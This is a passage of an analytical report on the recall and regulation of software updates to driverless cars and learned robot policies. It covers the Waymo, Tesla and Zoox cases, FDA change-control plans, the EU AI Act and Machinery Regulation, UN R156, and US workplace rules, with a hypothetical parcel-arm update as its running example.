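Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer break, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA's query is meant to determine why the later incidents happened. NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its findings may not come until early 2027.

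### Tesla's quick withdrawal and Zoox's single event

A more obvious fault can lead to a much faster response. In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta to a limited group of owners. Despite its name, it was a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the release within about a day, returned cars to the earlier version and issued a corrected one.

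Tesla rolled back its update quickly, partly because the regression was frequent and startling and each car had a driver to notice it. Waymo's fault appeared only at some stopped school buses, and many of its cars had nobody inside. Releasing the updates to a small group first would probably have revealed Tesla's fault within hours, but could easily have missed Waymo's for weeks.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet after a single event. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, before anyone had put out traffic cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the car reversed out with guidance from remote staff. Zoox notified NHTSA five days later and developed an update that improves how its cars detect and respond to smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026)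 puts the fleet at 105 vehicles and reports that the top US auto-safety official had warned the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

The recall covers software that Zoox installed between 23 April and 15 July, according to Carscoops (2026). Zoox found only one event of this kind, which isn't enough to show that an April update made the cars worse in smoke.

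With only one event, it is also hard to judge the repair from normal service alone. Suppose the fleet would have one such incident every 12 weeks on average, roughly the length of that period. Even without a fix, there would be about a 37% chance of no incident in the next 12 weeks. The chance of seeing none would fall to 5% after about 36 weeks. Zoox would learn more from deliberate tests with artificial smoke, or from simulation if it realistically reproduces how the sensors respond to smoke.

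### What recalls leave out

Recalls record failures, so they can't show how often updates succeed. Waymo's recall report describes a single release and doesn't say how many there were in total. One faulty release would be a 5% failure rate out of 20 releases, but 0.5% out of 200. These cases also don't show that approval boards are ineffective, because a release that a board stopped never reached the road and so couldn't lead to a recall.

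Faults that nobody reports are missing too. Austin found so many violations partly because it had a camera on every school bus. A district without cameras might have had the same problem and recorded almost none of it. In October 2025, NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven.

The counts also depend on who decides which incidents to include. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the violations missing from Waymo's count may never have led to a citation, or may have had a different cause. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The change in prediction can't explain any that came before 20 August.

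None of these documents contains the evidence that the Safety Board saw before it approved the August release. Waymo's method includes predicting how a release will behave and checking that prediction against the cars in service. If the company published the predicted and actual rates of illegal school-bus passes for that release, outsiders could tell whether Waymo had underestimated the fault or never tested for it.

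## What laws and standards require of updates

A team that retrains parcel arms seldom needs anyone's approval, just as Waymo needed none from NHTSA before it installed its August release. In the European Union, arms sold from 20 January 2027 will have to keep evidence that version 8 replaced version 7. The update will need a new safety assessment only if it makes the arms dangerous enough to require certain new protections. In the United States, no federal standard specifically covers retraining a warehouse robot. Medical devices and cars face stricter rules. Regulators of medical devices can approve planned changes in advance, and many car regulators inspect the process a company uses to release updates.

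### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and later software changes can require another review. This suits a fixed program better than a learned model that the company expects to retrain. A company can describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can install changes that follow it without applying again.

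The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts. The FDA doesn't regulate parcel arms, but the last column shows what a similar plan for them might contain.

| Part | What the company provides | Parcel-arm equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans and the performance they must reach | Retrain for soft bags up to 3 kg; success with boxes and tubes may fall by at most five points |
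| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and install each change | Mix in old episodes; run a fixed number of paired trials; start with two arms |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Staff sort fewer bags by hand, but tubes may slip and bags may swing; the speed limiter stays on |

According to the National Law Review, the protocol covers data management, retraining, evaluation and update procedures for each planned change. Under the FDA's previous edition of the guidance (2024), the method must also keep the device safe and effective for everyone it is meant to serve. For the parcel arms, this would mean testing version 8 on parcels from every depot that will receive it, not only those from the depot that supplied the training data.

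A company can't use a plan to get permission for general improvement. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), which describes the previous edition, reports that the FDA recommends a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test. The company should also state when it will install them, whether installation is automatic, and how much of the installed base will receive them, which allows for a canary release.

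Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. A plan for picking up bags would not cover training the arms to hand parcels to people, or releasing a candidate that failed the protocol's tests. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help companies decide when they need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

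The FDA's guidance on these plans isn't binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company can therefore propose a plan with a different structure. But the FDA's power to authorise plans comes from a law Congress passed in 2022, and a company can't use an authorised plan to release a change that the plan doesn't cover.

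The main strength of this approach is that the FDA sees the pass mark before the company has a candidate to favour. Its main weakness is that the company usually runs the later tests itself, and no outsider has to check the results before release. A plan that covers many retrainings should reduce the error allowance with each attempt, as Ma and Wu's gate does.

### The AI Act's similar rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before they go on sale. The high-risk category includes some AI used for safety in regulated products. Depending on the system, the provider either does the assessment itself or brings in an outside body.

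Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

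Under both the FDA's rules and the AI Act, a company benefits from deciding early what its updates may change. But the FDA reviews every plan before authorising it, while a provider that assesses its own system under the AI Act also assesses its own plan. The Act also has no equivalent of the FDA's separate protocol and impact assessment.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed for machines

In July 2026, the EU changed the AI Act's timetable and its treatment of machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

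The European Union also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the full high-risk rules. Only a few of the Act's articles still cover AI in machines, and Article 43 isn't one of them. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

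*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of requirements that the Commission has to carry over. The list includes the Act's rules on risk management, documentation, logging, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits Article 43, so the Commission doesn't have to copy that article's exemption for predetermined changes.

Parts of the idea may still apply. The list includes both the Act's documentation rules, which require a description of any predetermined changes, and its quality-management article, which requires procedures for managing modifications. A manufacturer could therefore have to write a plan for its updates without the law clearly stating what following the plan would exempt it from.

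The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the deadline for the new AI requirements. Until the Commission's additions apply, manufacturers must follow the regulation's existing rules.

### When a retrained arm counts as modified

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which is the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. These include a new conformity assessment. (People who modify a machine at home for their own use are exempt.) The modification can be digital, so retraining can qualify, but only if all three of these conditions hold:

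- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose the depot trains version 8 itself, and the arms start swinging heavy bags towards the walkway. If the existing speed limiter still protects people, the third condition isn't met and the depot needs no new assessment. If the arms now need a light curtain (a sensor that stops them when someone crosses a beam), and connecting it means changing the safety controller, the depot has substantially modified the arms. This is true even if the depot leaves out the curtain, because the condition is that the machine requires the protection.

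This rule is much narrower than the AI Act's. An update can make an arm riskier and still fall outside it if the existing protections are enough. That seems reasonable if the machine's guards work whatever the policy does, but less so if nobody has tested them with the new behaviour. The regulation doesn't set a number of trials for such tests.

The first condition could also exempt many updates. A manufacturer might state at sale that it will improve the arms through machine learning, and then treat every later version as planned, because the definition sets no minimum level of detail for a plan. However, the manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine. A manufacturer that plans for the arms to handle soft bags must therefore consider the hazard of swinging them fast before it sells the first arm.

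Even a new assessment might not involve anyone outside the depot. The regulation requires special assessment procedures only for the products listed in its Annex I, which includes circular saws and vehicle lifts but not industrial arms. The manufacturer of an unlisted machine assesses it alone, and so does a depot that has taken on the manufacturer's duties.

### Safety functions that keep learning

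Two of the Annex I categories cover safety components, and systems built into machines, that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* places them among six categories that require assessment by an independent third party, called a notified body.

A parcel policy usually won't belong in these categories, because the regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and picking up bags doesn't do that. But if the depot has no separate limiter and relies on the VLA to slow the robot near people, the VLA would ensure a safety function, and its manufacturer might need a notified body. This gives a legal reason, in addition to the engineering ones, to put the speed limit outside the policy.

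A conventional limiter has an easier route to certification. Annex I puts devices that detect people, and logic units that ensure safety functions, in a group with less strict rules. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), manufacturers can certify products in this group themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body too.

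The Omnibus treats safety in the AI Act similarly. Under its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a system meant only for automation or better performance does not perform a safety function. But the Act's new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people, which could cover a policy that moves a heavy arm. This may make little difference to the depot, because AI in a product counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product also needs third-party assessment. An ordinary parcel policy would therefore probably not have to meet the requirements due in 2028.

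Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only models that keep learning in service, or also those that learned during training and then stayed fixed. Intertek favours a broad reading based on what the system can do. The company sells testing and certification, so that reading would bring it work, but the term is ambiguous. Under the narrow reading, a team could avoid the category by freezing its safety model between releases, even if it retrained the model every week.

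Even when a notified body is involved, it may never examine the parcel policy. In *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the bodies agree to assess only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine. If a learned person-detector controls the limiter, they would assess the detector but not version 8.

The manufacturer can choose among several procedures. One is type-examination, in which the notified body examines a specimen design and issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must report changes that might affect the design's conformity. A detector retrained weekly would go through about 260 versions in five years, and the manufacturer would have to decide whether to report each one. Full quality assurance, in which the notified body assesses the company's quality system,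 probably suits frequent updates better. It resembles Waymo's safety case for its approval method, except that an outsider inspects the method.

Manufacturers have objected to the uncertainty. Four European trade associations asked to postpone the two machine-learning categories until at least 24 months after official guidance, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing that outside assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function. The associations dropped their request in March 2026 without giving a reason, though they still wanted to delay the cybersecurity rules.

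The guidance is still incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but that the editors of the chapter on AI safety functions had not yet fully agreed on it. The finished guide won't be binding, but manufacturers and authorities will probably rely on it.

### The evidence an arm has to keep

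The European Union has stricter requirements for software records than for new assessments. Its Machinery Regulation requires machines to store or provide several kinds of information.

| What the machine must do | Which machines | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the installed software it needs to operate safely | All | Available at all times |
| Collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | All | No period stated |
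| Log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | All | Five years after each upload |
| Record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year |

An arm must therefore keep evidence that somebody installed version 8 of the policy, but the five-year log of versions covers only safety software. The limiter clearly counts as safety software, but it is doubtful that the policy does when a separate limiter protects people. Three years after an accident, the depot might have to show which version of the limiter was running but not which version of the policy was commanding the arm.

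The five-year and one-year logs exist so that a company can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions don't give an injured worker or a private auditor a right to see the logs. They also don't require the training episodes, the test results, the name of the person who approved the update or a working copy of version 7.

National authorities can also ask for source code if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that people can understand, a definition that fits a model's several billion weights poorly. Authorities can separately demand all the documentation they need to establish conformity, which seems more useful for a learned policy.

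Some of the rules restrict learning itself. No machine may generate changes to its own settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving machine designed for varying levels of autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine-learning categories in Annex I cover only safety functions, but these limits apply to other functions too. An arm that learns to handle bags while in service may therefore have to meet them even if its manufacturer never needs a notified body.

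The trade associations' updated paper estimates the cost of the cybersecurity provisions, which include most of this record-keeping, at more than €1 million per platform architecture. That figure comes from companies seeking a delay, and much of the cost may be for protection against attacks rather than for logs. A draft European standard, which will be voluntary, covers how to design logs and collect evidence (iTeh Standards, *Safety of machinery*, 2026).

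### Version 8 in a European depot

If the depot is in the EU and bought its robot arms after 20 January 2027, its obligations depend on who planned the update and what protects people from the arm.

| Situation | New assessment | Main record on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer planned version 8, and the existing limiter is enough | No | Evidence of the software change |
| The depot trained version 8 without the manufacturer's planning for it, and the existing limiter is enough | No | Evidence of the software change |
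| The same unplanned update requires a light curtain and a modified safety controller | Yes, by the depot itself | Evidence of the software change, and the controller's new version for five years |
| The depot also changes the limiter's software | Only if the change meets all three conditions for a substantial modification | The limiter's new version for five years |
| A learned person-detector that keeps learning controls the limiter | Yes, by a notified body before sale | Versions for five years; data on safety decisions for one |

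The table omits the number of tubes that version 8 places successfully because the regulation protects people more than goods. Forgetting can still become a legal matter, since the regulation's list of control-system hazards includes a held object falling or being thrown. A policy that starts dropping tubes over a walkway therefore creates a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

Arms put on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027 don't need these logs added. A depot with such an arm could install version 8 without creating a new record on the arm, unless the update amounts to a substantial modification.

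The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, may require more. It also uses the term "substantial modification", but for changes that affect cybersecurity. One example is a feature update that adds a new input to an application, which attackers might exploit (European Union, 2024). If version 8 needs a new parcel-type field from the scheduler, it might count as a substantial modification under the Act. An update that changes only the weights probably wouldn't, even if it made the arm swing faster.

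### Rules for the update process

Car regulators in many countries control how manufacturers release software. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires a carmaker to have a certified software update management system, the set of procedures it uses to prepare, document and send updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The vehicle also needs approval for the way it receives updates.

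For each update, the carmaker must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the software is compatible with their configuration. It must also determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. If it does, the carmaker has to go back to the approval authority. A software identification number links the relevant software to the approval, so an inspector can check what a car should be running.

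The vehicle has to verify that an update is authentic and intact. If installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This rollback requirement covers only failed or interrupted installations, which is less than the depot needs. It wouldn't have applied to Waymo's August release, which installed correctly.

A similar regulation for parcel arms would require the team to have a target list, a compatibility check and a record when sending version 8 to all forty arms. The team could still send a policy that had lost the ability to hold tubes, unless another rule required it to test that skill.

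China's rules give the government more control over updates before release. A February 2025 notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator requires carmakers to test updates adequately and file them with the authorities before sending them out. Under rules from 2021, carmakers also need prior approval for updates that add or change automated-driving functions. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, has covered the update process for new vehicle models since January 2026. Its requirements broadly resemble those of the UN regulation.

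These measures apply to road vehicles. For a robot fleet, the most useful part may be that they separate filing from approval. A depot could record every retraining but require a manager's approval only when the update changes a task, a speed or the space in which the arm works. The risk is that a harmful change could look routine, as Waymo's in August might have, and be recorded without a manager's approval.

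### What robot standards cover

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It sets requirements for functions such as protective stops and speed limits, and for robots that share space with people. It doesn't set criteria for accepting a retrained policy, such as how many trials to run or how much forgetting to allow. A depot could change the policy every week and still follow the standard, as long as it kept its limiter reliable.

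The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another law makes it compulsory. In the EU, if the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but then has to justify it.

A stop function is harder to rely on in a humanoid robot. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone if it loses power. ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, addresses this kind of hazard. If the robot balances with a learned policy, an update could affect its ability to stop safely. The limiter that protects people from version 8 would then be a poor example to follow, and the team would need evidence about the updated balance policy. The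 draft defines its scope by how a robot stays upright, so the finished standard may not settle how to approve retraining.

### What the United States leaves uncovered

If the depot were in the United States, it wouldn't need federal permission to install version 8 or have a specific federal duty to log the policy version, test old skills or keep version 7 available. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. But its general rules require employers to guard machines and protect workers from recognised serious hazards, so a depot that knowingly ran an arm too fast near people could face enforcement.

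The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary. OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, but a standard is less useful as evidence about policy updates if it has no test for them. An inspector could more easily show that a robot lacked a speed limiter than that version 8 of its policy had been tested in too few trials.

An employer must report a worker's death in an accident to OSHA within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. The report doesn't have to include the robot's policy version or update history. Employers don't have to report crushed tubes or near misses, so a fault spreading through several companies' fleets could remain unknown until it injures someone.

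The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates home robots instead. Companies don't generally need its approval before selling or updating a robot, but they must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard within 24 hours of learning of it. This duty helps only if the company can tell that an update caused the problem. If it has overwritten the old weights and kept no list of which homes received the new ones, it may struggle to report the defect accurately or repair every affected robot.
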